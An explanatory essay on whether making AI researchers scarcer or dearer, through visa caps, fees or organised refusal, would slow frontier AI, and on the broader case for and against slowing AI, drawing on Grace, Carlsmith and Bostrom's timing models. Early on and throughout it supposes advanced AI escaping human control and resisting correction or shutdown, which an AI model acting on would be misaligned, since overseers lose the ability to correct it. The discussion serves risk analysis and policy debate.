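# Raising the cost of AI research labour, and the case for and against slowing AI development

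## What does raising the cost of AI research labour mean, and how could it slow AI?

Raising the cost of AI research labour is one proposed way to slow AI development. Research labour is the thinking and engineering work of improving AI. People have done most of it so far, though AI systems now do a growing share. A government could make this labour scarcer or more expensive by capping visas or charging a fee for each foreign hire, and researchers could do the same by refusing certain work. Supporters hope this would slow progress at the frontier, meaning the most capable current models and the few companies that build them.

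Supporters of the proposal fear loss of control, in which advanced AI pursues its own aims and people can no longer correct or stop it. They think slower progress would give people more time to learn how to prevent this. Whether slowing AI is worthwhile is a separate question from whether making researchers more expensive would slow it, and many people would answer yes to one and no to the other.

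### What goes into a frontier model

A model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT is a very large set of numbers, which computers adjust step by step until the model produces the kind of output its makers want. It learns from data such as text, images, code and practice problems. The final round of learning uses training compute, and the experiments before it use research compute. Research labour is the work people do to decide how to use the data and compute, and to make the experiments and training run.

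Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides that work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee training. Researchers choose what to try, and they spend much of their day on small trials. A researcher might suspect that a different mix of data would help, train one small model on the current mix and another on the new one, compare them, and test the better mix again at a larger scale. Many ideas fail at this stage. Those that succeed go into a final training run, which may last weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, with no guarantee that it will work, according to the passages of Anthropic's share prospectus in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

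The trials use far more computing power than the final run. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs behind its released models. The rest went on experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data. This estimate covers one company in one year, but it suggests how much computing power researchers direct before the final run.

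Researchers aim for algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more capability out of the same computing power. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates its pace at about sixfold a year, so a level of capability that takes 600 units of training compute one year takes about 100 the next. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that such improvements make up 60 to 80 per cent of overall AI progress, and that bigger training runs and more data supply the rest. Algorithmic progress depends on computers for experiments as well as on labour. The essay gives the example of AI tools that make engineering 1.6 times faster but speed up overall progress by only 1.15 or 1.2 times. If the same proportions held in reverse, losing 10 per cent of engineering speed would slow progress by 3 or 4 per cent. This figure is a guess based on an estimate, so it indicates only the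 rough scale of the effect.

AI developers spend more on computing than on staff. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Some of that computing power serves customers, but Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least 66 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have published accounts that list staff spending separately. In Epoch AI's breakdown, MiniMax spent $142 million on research computing and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $183 million and $72 million in the first half of that year. Each therefore spent two and a half to three times as much on research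 computing as on its entire payroll. Because wages are the smaller expense, a company can absorb a large rise in researchers' pay, though this doesn't mean it could do without them.

The frontier workforce is also small. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the company filing cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That figure includes people who sell the product or handle its contracts. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, estimates that the United States has about 50,000 to 200,000 AI jobs of every kind. A restriction aimed at the frontier has to reach a few thousand people within that much larger, loosely defined group.

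### How researchers become scarcer or dearer

Governments could raise the cost of AI research labour through visas, which they already control. The main US visa for skilled foreign workers is the H-1B. Employers register hundreds of thousands of candidates a year for 85,000 new visas, and a lottery decides who may apply, as Kraus explains in *Trump’s Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (2025). Universities and some other employers are exempt from the cap. A government that wanted fewer foreign researchers could lower the cap or change the odds of the lottery. It could also charge for entry. Since September 2025, the United States has required a $100,000 payment on certain petitions. Caldwell reports in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B visa fee requirement for another year* (2026) that the requirement will run until September 2027 and that a court fight over it continues.

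Visa restrictions could be a powerful way to slow AI research, though limits on H-1Bs may affect fewer researchers than the number educated abroad suggests. Kraus cites an estimate that 72 per cent of elite AI researchers took their first degree outside the United States, and a 2021 survey in which 69 per cent of US-based AI researchers called visa and immigration problems a serious obstacle to good research. But researchers who grew up abroad don't necessarily hold H-1Bs, as they may have green cards, citizenship or a different visa. Anthropic had 219 H-1B approvals over the fiscal years 2021 to 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Even if all of those people still work there, they make up about 4 per cent of the staff. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that policies which "restrain the flow of professional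 and technical talent" could hurt its recruitment, although prospectuses list nearly every possible risk.

A government might instead leave the number of visas alone and limit who may do AI work. It could bar H-1B holders from AI jobs, or reserve some of those jobs for citizens, as it already does with certain federal posts. But AI work is hard to define. Economists routinely fit regression lines to data, which is machine learning on some definitions. A strict reading of the rule would exclude these economists, while a loose one would let any AI engineer avoid the rule by changing job title.

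Researchers can also withhold their own labour. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggests helping researchers organise and jointly stop their work if they think it might kill everyone. This requires no legislation, but it does require enough people to refuse, in jobs that others cannot easily fill.

Finally, companies drive up pay by bidding against each other for researchers. Kraus describes nine-figure pay packages for top researchers and a reported Meta offer that could have been worth more than $1 billion over six years.

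Bidding of this kind raises the cost of research labour without slowing AI development, and may well speed it up. Suppose a researcher earns $500,000 a year and the work is worth $550,000 to the company. A yearly tax of $100,000 on the post brings the cost to $600,000, and the company drops the post. Suppose instead that there is no tax, but rival companies come to value the same work more highly and bid the salary up to $600,000. The employer's cost is the same, but the researcher receives the extra money, which gives physicists, bankers and students a reason to move into AI research. *America’s Self-Inflicted Brain Drain*, an article in the journal *Intereconomics*, reports that US AI jobs typically pay 30 to 70 per cent more than equivalent ones in Europe, and a gap that large draws people across the Atlantic.

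Quotas also raise salaries, because when fewer researchers may enter, those already inside can ask for more. High pay alone is therefore no evidence that a restriction is working. Testing that requires counting researchers or, better, their hours of research. When one company hires a researcher away from another, the total amount of research hardly changes, however high the salary.

### From a higher cost to a safer outcome

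For a labour restriction to make the world safer, five things have to be true, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. The measure makes research labour scarcer or dearer for frontier companies in particular. A blanket cut in H-1B visas falls on every skilled occupation, and may mostly miss the few thousand people who matter.
2. Companies respond by buying fewer hours of research. They could pay the fee and carry on, recruit at home, open an office in another country or give the work to AI systems.
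3. Fewer hours slow the frontier. They may not if the lost hours were the least useful ones, or if researchers were already queuing for computers.
4. People use the extra time well, above all for safety research, meaning work that makes AI more reliable, understandable and controllable. A restriction that also shuts out safety researchers eats into its own benefit.
5. Less careful developers do not gain enough to cancel the benefit. If restricted work moves to a laxer country or company (displacement, for short), the frontier may advance just as fast in worse hands.

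This chain is fragile because every step has to hold. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would have about a one-in-three chance. Some failures would also do more harm than others. If companies simply pay the fee, the measure burdens employers and immigrants for no benefit. If the lead passes to reckless developers, the world becomes more dangerous than it would have been without the restriction.

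Still, each link can hold partly, and judging it as simply sound or broken makes the proposal look weaker than it is. Grace complains that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force that isn't zero as unlimited, so they count a rule as worthless if it fails to stop every dangerous project. Only some companies will pay the fee, and some of the work will stop rather than move. The argument depends on how much of each happens, and researchers can try to measure most of these amounts.

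### Where the idea came from

When Grace wrote in December 2022, many people who feared extinction from AI had spent years trying to design a safe version first and had dismissed the idea of slowing the dangerous kind. She uses "slowing" to include lowering the general speed of progress, moving effort from dangerous work to other work, and halting some kinds of work until people have good reason to think them safe. Labour measures could serve any of these aims. A general cut in visas would lower the overall speed, a bar on AI jobs would push people into other fields, and a collective refusal to work could halt a single line of research. Grace also describes an objection from the blogger Scott Alexander that people have raised ever since, which is that safety-minded campaigners will mostly slow down the United States and its more careful companies, and so let everyone else win the race.

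Others then applied the idea to immigration policy. The most drastic proposal would end high-skilled immigration programmes. Milder ones would bar H-1B holders from AI work, or use public science funding to steer people towards other subjects. Part of the appeal is that politicians could support these policies without believing in AI catastrophe. Those on the right who want less immigration have their own reasons for a cut, while those on the left could still welcome skilled foreigners who work in other fields.

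Some opponents of visa limits predict much the same effect. *High-Skilled Immigration and International Students Are Good For the U.S.*, a letter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, warns that making work and student visas harder to get damages American competitiveness in AI and innovation worldwide. Agreement between people with opposite aims is some evidence that the predicted direction is right. But the letter is about innovation in general, and the frontier companies may be the last to run short of people because they can offer enormous pay.

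The immigration proposal immediately drew objections, many of them practical. Safety research also depends on immigrants, and visa trouble has already pushed some safety researchers out of the country. Immigration is one of the most bitterly contested issues in American politics, so AI safety advocates who campaign to restrict it could lose the goodwill they need to pass rules aimed directly at AI. Critics also asked why a proposal meant to reduce AI work should restrict only foreigners. Defenders reasonably replied that the law already gives the state far more say over a visa holder's job than over a citizen's.

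Refusing to support even a temporary change in visa rules is weak evidence for the argument that people who say they expect AI to kill everyone may not expect it all that strongly. A single supporter has almost no chance of changing the law and a good chance of losing friends over it, so a sincere believer would also stay silent.

Other critics thought the policy should be reversed. Where migration rules keep workers out, employers have more reason to replace labour with machines, so admitting more people, particularly outside the technology industry, might weaken the demand for AI. *Strategic High Skill Immigration* argues for concentrating talent in one place for a different reason. If the best researchers move to the leading country, its lead grows, the pressure to cut corners eases, and a single government can regulate work that would otherwise need a treaty. The essay acknowledges that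 concentrating talent may also speed up dangerous technology. It argues that ideas about safety would spread faster too, but that it is hard to say which effect would be larger.

Another proposal, which falls between the two camps, is to persuade countries with modest AI industries, such as Canada, Switzerland or Singapore, to take in more Chinese scientists. That would slow China without speeding up the United States. It would also divert some scientists who would otherwise have gone to America, which would appeal to people who want AI as a whole to arrive later, but much less to those who mainly want the West to stay ahead.

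## Why do some people think slowing AI development is good in almost every case?

Many people who fear losing control of AI see a slowdown as insurance. If advanced AI turns out to be dangerous, the extra time could prevent a disaster, and if it turns out to be safe, people get its benefits somewhat later. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* takes this view and tells AI safety researchers and effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) that slowing down seems to be among the most effective and robust ways to reduce the risk.

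Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Making advanced AI safe takes time. Researchers have to learn how to understand and control it, and institutions have to adapt to it.
2. Capability research, meaning work that makes AI more able, sets the deadline. Once someone builds a system that people can't control, further safety research comes too late.
3. Slower capability research leaves more time before the deadline, and people would use some of it well.
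4. If AI is dangerous, the extra time lowers the chance of catastrophe. If it isn't, the delay costs little by comparison.
5. So slowing AI is robustly good.

"Robustly good" here means good on most plausible views of the risk. A seat belt is robustly good because it helps whether crashes are common or rare. Grace puts slowing dangerous technology in this category. She contrasts it with urging superpowers to race towards such a technology, which helps only if a detailed theory about the race is right, and is terrible if that theory is wrong.

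Statements from people who build frontier AI support the first two premises. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies describe a real risk that capabilities will outpace people's ability to understand or control them. OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed the letter. Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no company has solved alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". These are opinions rather than measurements, but the people who hold them know the systems well and have commercial reasons to say the opposite.

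The claim that delay does little harm is weaker. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* compares slowing AI that was never going to have much effect soon to still using 2016's smartphones today, which would be annoying but hardly a tragedy. But the comparison only covers AI that is harmless because it is weak. A powerful AI that happened to be safe might cure diseases, and people would die of those diseases while it was delayed.

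Whether a policy seems robustly good also depends on what a person already believes. Someone who sees a rival country as the greatest danger will think it robustly good to stay ahead of that country. Someone who credits technology with most of humanity's gains will start with a strong presumption against slowing any of it. This is a problem for appeals to robustness even if both people are wrong, because such appeals are meant to persuade people who disagree.

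### Grace's complaint about ambition

Grace spends most of her essay arguing against the reasons people give for refusing to consider a slowdown. She sketches a conversation with people who have spent 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, undeterred by how ambitious that was. When they give up and someone suggests stopping the dangerous kind of AI instead, they reply that this would require coordinating many people, and that they aren't delusional.

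She complains that the same people who were enthusiastic about tackling huge technical obstacles showed little interest in tackling huge political ones. The political problem isn't obviously harder, since the technical plan requires someone to make machines capable of conquering the world acceptably safe before anyone else builds unsafe ones.

She also thinks restraint is much more common than people assume. US regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early genetic engineers halted some of their own experiments and then wrote rules for the rest. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning, even though no explicit agreement between countries prevents it. Even where nobody objects, progress can be slow. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one seriously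 tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

These cases refute the claim that nobody ever holds back a useful technology. They don't show that waiting is wise, and the vaccine example suggests it may not be. AI companies also have far more money at stake than anyone ever had in cloning.

Grace thinks even a delay of a year or two could be very valuable. Safety research and policy work would continue during that time. A year contains eight billion person-years, so the delay could be worthwhile even if only a tiny share went to something useful. Governments change, and a rival who refuses to cooperate today may be more willing later. Public opinion can also change fast, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the covid pandemic, so during a one-year delay people might come to support several more years.

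Despite her reputation as an advocate, she only tentatively guesses that some near-term slowing would be good, and says she could go either way. She also takes seriously some reasons why speed might be safer, such as that steady progress produces fewer surprises, or that developers who can delay only for a limited time should save the delay for later. The essay makes a much stronger case for studying slowdowns than for any particular slowdown.

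### Building the brakes

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, made a more guarded case in March 2026. He argued that at each stage of AI development, people need enough time to make sure the next stage's systems won't destroy them. He thinks opponents of restraint often avoid this point. In his view, if they admit that humanity survives some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, and still reject slowing down, they are accepting that humanity dies in those scenarios.

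This is a good answer to people who accept that we could lose control of AI but object to slowing its development. It won't persuade people who think loss of control is fantasy, and Carlsmith says he is setting that disagreement aside.

Carlsmith is most confident about "building the brakes", his term for creating the ability to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. Within one country, a law could require a company to submit a safety case before each potentially dangerous step. This is a documented argument that the planned system is safe, and a neutral regulator would have to accept it before the company could continue. Carlsmith wants safety cases to be at least as detailed as those required for nuclear power or commercial flight. He prefers checks at every new level of capability to a single long pause, partly because they give developers a way to earn permission to continue.

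Creating the ability to slow AI development requires much less agreement than using it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent and someone who puts it at 50 per cent will disagree about whether to stop today, but both have reason to want the option to stop.

Carlsmith also describes several ways in which restraint could backfire:

- An international regime might need such intrusive monitoring and enforcement that whoever runs it gains dangerous power, above all if one project or one country ends up controlling advanced AI. This worries him most.
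- Democracies might give up ground to authoritarian governments.
- A clumsy campaign could cause a political backlash without making anything safer.
- Untried methods and idle chips could pile up during the restriction and cause a sudden jump afterwards.
- The whole effort could fail, and the people involved might have done more good elsewhere.

A visa cap largely avoids the danger he fears most, since it doesn't put AI under anyone's central control. But it could easily cause a backlash, and it is a poor way to slow AI development. A cap limits how many people may enter regardless of what systems they build, so a company can't regain speed by making its models safer.

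### Whether anyone uses the extra time

The argument for slowing AI development depends on people using the added time. For example, suppose capability research has to complete 6 units of work before someone builds a dangerous system, and it completes 2 units a year. Safety research then has three years, and at 1 unit a year it will complete 3 units in that time.

| | Capability work per year | Years until the deadline | Safety work per year | Safety work done in time |
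|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Capability research alone at half speed | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Both at half speed | 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |

Halving the speed of capability research alone doubles the safety work done by the deadline. Halving the speed of both safety and capability research delays the deadline by three years but doesn't change the amount of safety work done by then. In general, that amount is 6 times the yearly safety work divided by the yearly capability work, so it depends only on the ratio of the two speeds.

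This is why many people in the field talk about differential technological development rather than just slowing down. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, defines it as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that increase safety, so a rule that slows all research equally doesn't qualify. Nielsen traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

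A slowdown could still do some good, because either kind gives institutions three more years. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) argues that rapid change will strain social institutions that are already fragile, and that a slower pace would give people a chance to adapt. In three years, a legislature could set up income support for people who lose their jobs, workers could retrain, and companies could fix software before AI-assisted hackers attack it.

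None of this happens automatically, since a legislature that ignores AI for three years can ignore it for six. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* also points out that if the world lingers near a dangerous level of capability, thieves have longer to steal a powerful model and more people get hold of the technology. Without useful preparation, the delay could do net harm. Grace's eight billion person-years are available in both kinds of slowdown, so we can't use that figure to judge whether safety research comes out ahead.

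There is an older argument that even uniform slowing favours safety. Yudkowsky (2013) made it in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, where "FAI" means friendly AI, or AI with aims that are good for people. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* sets out the reasoning. Safety research probably depends more than capability research on insights that build on one another, so adding staff speeds it up less. By the same logic, cutting staff should slow it less. For example, suppose the deadline for safety work comes when capability research reaches 6 units. If halving both workforces cut capability research from 2 units a year to 1, but safety research only from 1 to 0.8, researchers would finish 4.8 units of safety work by the deadline instead of 3.

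The logic is sound, but the premise is less accurate than it was in 2013, when safety research was mostly theory. Much of that research now consists of experiments on working models, which extra people and computers speed up in much the same way as they speed up capability research. Some of the advantage may remain, but we can't assume it is large.

### A general restriction also removes safety researchers

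A blanket limit on visas would probably slow both safety and capability research, because safety teams also recruit foreigners, often with the same training as capability researchers. This could even be worse than an equal slowdown, because capability research may depend more on computing power and so be slowed less by losing people.

Suppose a restriction removes a tenth of the researchers on each side. Capability research slows by only 3.5 per cent, in line with the rough guess in *My picture of the present in AI* about lost engineering speed. Its pace falls from 2 units a year to 1.93, and the deadline moves back by less than six weeks. If safety research depends so heavily on people that it slows by the full 10 per cent, it finishes about 2.8 units by the deadline instead of 3, which leaves the world slightly less prepared for AI even though the restriction slowed it.

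These numbers only illustrate the danger. Safety researchers also use computers and AI tools, so they might lose no more speed than capability researchers. But a restriction improves the balance only if it slows capability research by a larger proportion than safety research, and nothing in a general visa limit would cause that.

Depending on its details, a measure could hinder safety research more or less than it hinders AI companies. A frontier company can pay a $100,000 visa fee far more easily than a small safety charity can. But universities are exempt from the H-1B cap, so lowering the cap would affect companies while sparing some academic safety researchers.

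Lawmakers could try to exempt safety work, but it is as hard to define as AI work in general. For example, training chatbots on human judgements of their answers makes them both better behaved and more useful to customers. Under an exemption, employers would have an incentive to describe such work as safety research.

An organised refusal by researchers comes much closer to slowing only capability research. People who refuse to make models more powerful can still work on making them safer, and those who change jobs to do so improve the ratio of safety to capability research by adding to the first and reducing the second. This works only if companies can't easily replace them.

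Grace argues that slowing AI development does not require much expertise, because even poorly informed regulation slows it down. She is probably right about the total amount of research. But if the purpose is to let safety research catch up, it matters a lot which research slows down, and a poorly informed rule is unlikely to slow the right research.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

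Another objection is that safety researchers can't study behaviour that no existing model shows. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing like a general-purpose AI to experiment on and worked mostly on theory. Critics of a pause think that little of this theory turned out to be useful, and that progress came once researchers could test ideas on language models. If they are right, safety researchers would soon run out of useful work during a freeze on capabilities.

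Readers of *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* offered two replies. One is that people have put very little effort into alignment theory compared with AI as a whole, so it is too early to say that theory can't work. If research does get stuck, governments can end the pause and let capabilities rise slowly. The other reply responds to a comparison between aligning future AI and trying to make jetliners safe in the age of turboprops. The reader says that even the turboprops aren't safe yet. Most stay in the air, but now and then one crashes and nobody fully understands why. Today's models are in a similar state, so researchers already have plenty to study.

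The second reply seems right for now, but it gets weaker the longer a freeze lasts, because researchers will eventually have learned most of what they can from a given generation of models.

A slowdown has much less of this problem. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* favours a version in which about as much progress as in 2025 would take five to ten years. New models would keep arriving, and researchers would have longer with each.

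The timing of a slowdown also matters. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* describes a "critical window" before a danger arrives, when preparation achieves the most because researchers can experiment on systems similar to the ones they are worried about and AI can help with the research. Suppose, in the earlier example, that safety research completes 0.5 units a year during the first half of the capability work and 1.5 units a year during the second half. Without a slowdown, it still finishes 3 units. Halving the speed of capability research during either half adds a year and a half, but that extra time produces 0.75 units of safety work in the first half and three times as much, 2.25 units, in the second.

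Carlsmith has another reason to value time late in AI development highly. He thinks human alignment researchers are too few and too slow, and he places much of his hope in AI systems that do the work themselves. Extra time is more useful once those systems exist and people can trust them.

Visa policy is badly suited to this kind of timing. A student whom the government turns away this year might not have joined a frontier company for another five years, so legislators can't choose when the delay will happen. If the employees who signed the open letter are right that companies could be close to automating AI research, the objection that it is too early to slow down is much weaker, but a measure that takes years to work would come too late.

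### How far "robustly good" holds

Even an ideal slowdown, which stops exactly the right work and ends at the right moment, is worthwhile only at some levels of risk from AI. Carlsmith complains that some advocates talk as if it were always worthwhile, even when that risk is 1 per cent or less, and ignore how fast the risk is falling. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible during a slowdown. Carlsmith puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its future) from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent a year, and supposes for the sake of argument that safe superintelligence would remove that risk.

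Bostrom distinguishes state risks, which build up for as long as people stay in a situation, from step risks, which come from making a particular transition. According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online discussion of his book, he judges the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it.

Suppose that each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining risk from AI but adds 0.1 percentage points of risk from other causes. If the AI risk is 20 per cent, the first year of delay removes 2 points, twenty times what it adds. If the AI risk is 1 per cent, the first year removes 0.1 points and the two effects cancel out. Below 1 per cent, waiting makes the world less safe. Delay also removes no AI risk, however high that risk is, if nobody uses the time to reduce it.

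The ability to slow AI development has the strongest claim to being good in almost every case. Almost anyone who thinks catastrophe is a real possibility should want it, as long as the law prevents the people who control it from abusing their power. Slowing capability research while safety research continues is also good across a wide range of views, at least when the risk is well above 1 per cent and the delay comes late enough to be useful. Slowing all AI research equally appeals mainly to people who trust institutions to make good use of the extra time. A general cut in research labour isn't good in almost every case, because it could leave less safety work finished by the deadline than if governments had done nothing.

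## What is lost by waiting?

People are already dying of things that safe, advanced AI could prevent, so each year of delay could mean more deaths. Someone can oppose delay for this reason even if they accept that AI might kill everyone. AI that did research better than human scientists might cure cancer and heart disease, perhaps even ageing, and it could make poor countries rich.

Some supporters of a slowdown take these losses seriously. A blogger at Planned Obsolescence who wants AI companies to move much more slowly writes that about 150,000 people die each day, and thinks sufficiently advanced technology could in some sense prevent nearly all of these deaths. The blogger adds that anyone who thought scientists might cure cancer by 2200 should expect a good chance of a cure within years of developing AI that can do the scientists' work.

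### When Bostrom would launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky heart surgery on a patient who may die in the operation but will certainly die of the disease without it. He thinks this is a better comparison than Russian roulette, where anyone who refuses to play is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, so refusing to build superintelligence isn't safe for people now alive.

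In the paper, Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and judges outcomes by how long and how well they live. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that safe superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. At that rate, the average person would live another 1,400 years.

In the simplest version of his model, the only choices are to launch now or never. If *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone, launching gives each person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years of life, compared with 40 years if they never launch. The two are equal when *x* is about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest risk worth taking would fall to 33 per cent. But neither figure justifies launching at that risk if people can wait until the risk is lower.

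The fuller model lets them wait while safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year, so each further year removes less. Meanwhile people keep dying at the usual rate. So waiting is worthwhile at first and then stops being worthwhile, and rearranging Bostrom's formula gives the level of risk at which to launch:

risk at launch = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the yearly death rate afterwards, and r is the continuous rate at which safety work lowers the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and m₁ at 1/1,400, or about 0.07 per cent. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105, and people should launch once the risk has fallen to 18.6 per cent.

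These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
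| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and safety research is neither very fast nor useless. Very fast research soon removes most of the risk, so there is little reason to keep waiting, and if research achieves nothing, people die during the wait while the risk stays the same.

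Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, discounting future years of life by 3 per cent a year lengthens the best wait from 9.4 years to 11.3. Assuming that life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now shortens the best wait to 6.7 years. If people also value each extra year less the more years they have, the best wait rises to 8.4 years. Even with this more cautious assumption, launching superintelligence after that wait carries a 20.6 per cent chance of killing everyone.

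The death rate has a much larger effect, and Bostrom's is too high for judging short delays. He uses a constant 2.5 per cent a year, which gives people 40 more years on average. Because most deaths come in old age, only about 0.75 per cent of the world's people die in a given year. Using that rate in the formula lowers the acceptable risk at launch from 18.6 per cent to about 6 per cent. Someone who starts at 20 per cent risk should then wait roughly ten years rather than eight months, even allowing for today's population dying faster as it ages. Bostrom weighs the right things, but this simplification is part of why he favours such short delays.

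Bostrom also expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the finished system to study. This can favour building the system quickly and then pausing before launch, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system is five years away, and safety work removes 5 per cent of the risk a year until then. Once the system exists, the rate rises to 70 per cent a year for about four months, then falls to 25 per cent for a year and lower after that. If the starting risk is 50 per cent, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years after the system arrives. If people could also choose how quickly to build it, the best plan would be to skip the five-year wait and launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

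Restricting research labour does nearly the opposite of what this advice recommends, since it slows the approach and doesn't guarantee a pause at the end. But the advice also depends on the high death rate, because arriving sooner saves fewer people when fewer are dying. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

### A break-even sum

A simpler calculation uses the real death rate. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76 per cent. The lower figure of 150,000 a day gives 0.67 per cent, so 0.75 per cent is a fair round number.

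Suppose safe superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrives. During a one-year delay, 0.75 per cent of the people now alive would die, while extinction would kill all of them. The delay therefore saves lives on balance only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The threshold is a little lower when the risk of extinction without a delay is high, because AI might otherwise have killed some of the people who die during the delay. At a risk of 20 per cent, the threshold is about 0.6 points.

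If a year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk, it passes this test when that risk is above about 7 per cent. With Carlsmith's figure for other existential catastrophes, the threshold was 1 per cent. Counting ordinary deaths therefore makes delay considerably harder to justify, but it still passes for people who put the risk at 20 per cent.

The threshold changes with what AI would actually do for people:

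| What safe superintelligence would do | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| Prevent every death | 0.75 points |
| Prevent half of all deaths | 0.38 points |
| Have an even chance of preventing half of all deaths | 0.19 points |
| Give each person ten more years | 0.15 points |
| Make every year of life twice as good, but no longer | 1.25 points |

In the fourth row, the 0.75 per cent of people who die during a one-year delay each lose ten years of life. In an extinction, everyone loses 50 years, the 40 they could already expect plus the ten that AI would have added. In the last row, people have 40 years left, each worth two of today's, and everyone loses the equivalent of one year out of 80 to the delay. Ending poverty could therefore matter as much as ending disease, although doubling the quality of everyone's life is a generous assumption.

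The slow arrival of benefits makes less difference than one might expect. If clinical trials hold back the cures until ten years after launch, a one-year delay in AI moves them to year eleven, and a year's worth of people still die who would otherwise have lived. The threshold falls substantially, to about 0.19 points, if testing and hospital building can go ahead without frontier AI, so that a year's delay in AI sets the cures back by only three months.

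The same calculation applies to shorter delays. In the earlier example, removing a tenth of all researchers delayed the dangerous system by less than six weeks. If superintelligence would prevent every death, that delay would lead to nearly 7 million deaths, and it would have to cut the risk by about 0.08 percentage points to make up for them. That is a small reduction to expect from six weeks that researchers use well. But in the example, slightly less safety work was also done by the deadline, in which case the restriction would lead to those deaths without making anyone safer.

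### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom's better-known argument concerns a far larger loss. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It has about 10¹³ stars, and if each could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at a time. On these figures, each second of delay in settling it loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives.

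Bostrom nonetheless argues against hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of what is possible, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If a civilisation could last a billion years, raising the chance that it exists by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of that time, or 10 million years. Bostrom therefore says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. In the break-even sum, which counts only people now alive, the same reduction justifies a delay of about 16 months.

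The two answers differ because they count different people. On an impersonal view, a possible future life counts as much as an existing one, so the people who die during a delay are a very small part of the total. On a person-affecting view, an action matters only through its effects on particular people, and never being born harms nobody. So someone who dies the year before a cure loses all the years it would have given them, and the billions of people who will live later don't make up for that loss.

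Bostrom's 2003 paper already said that people who hold a person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, and have to weigh death from old age against a catastrophe that destroys the species. His 2026 paper works out that balance and leaves the impersonal view for later work, so it isn't simply a change of mind.

It is hard to find a compromise between the two views, because one side includes 10²³ people, and giving each of them even a tiny weight decides the result. But counting them does not automatically favour restrictions on AI. If a restriction raised the risk of extinction by even a hundredth of a percentage point, for example by giving the lead to a reckless developer, no plausible saving of time or money could make up for it.

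The mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom has also misjudged what living people want. Haggstrom says in *Full speed ahead!* that he cares about future generations and that the 2026 model gives this no weight. Bostrom does consider love for relatives, but only for those already alive, and he argues that wanting more time for one's grandchildren roughly cancels out wanting an early cure for one's parents. Haggstrom is right that this leaves something out, since living people can want humanity to continue just as they can want longer lives.

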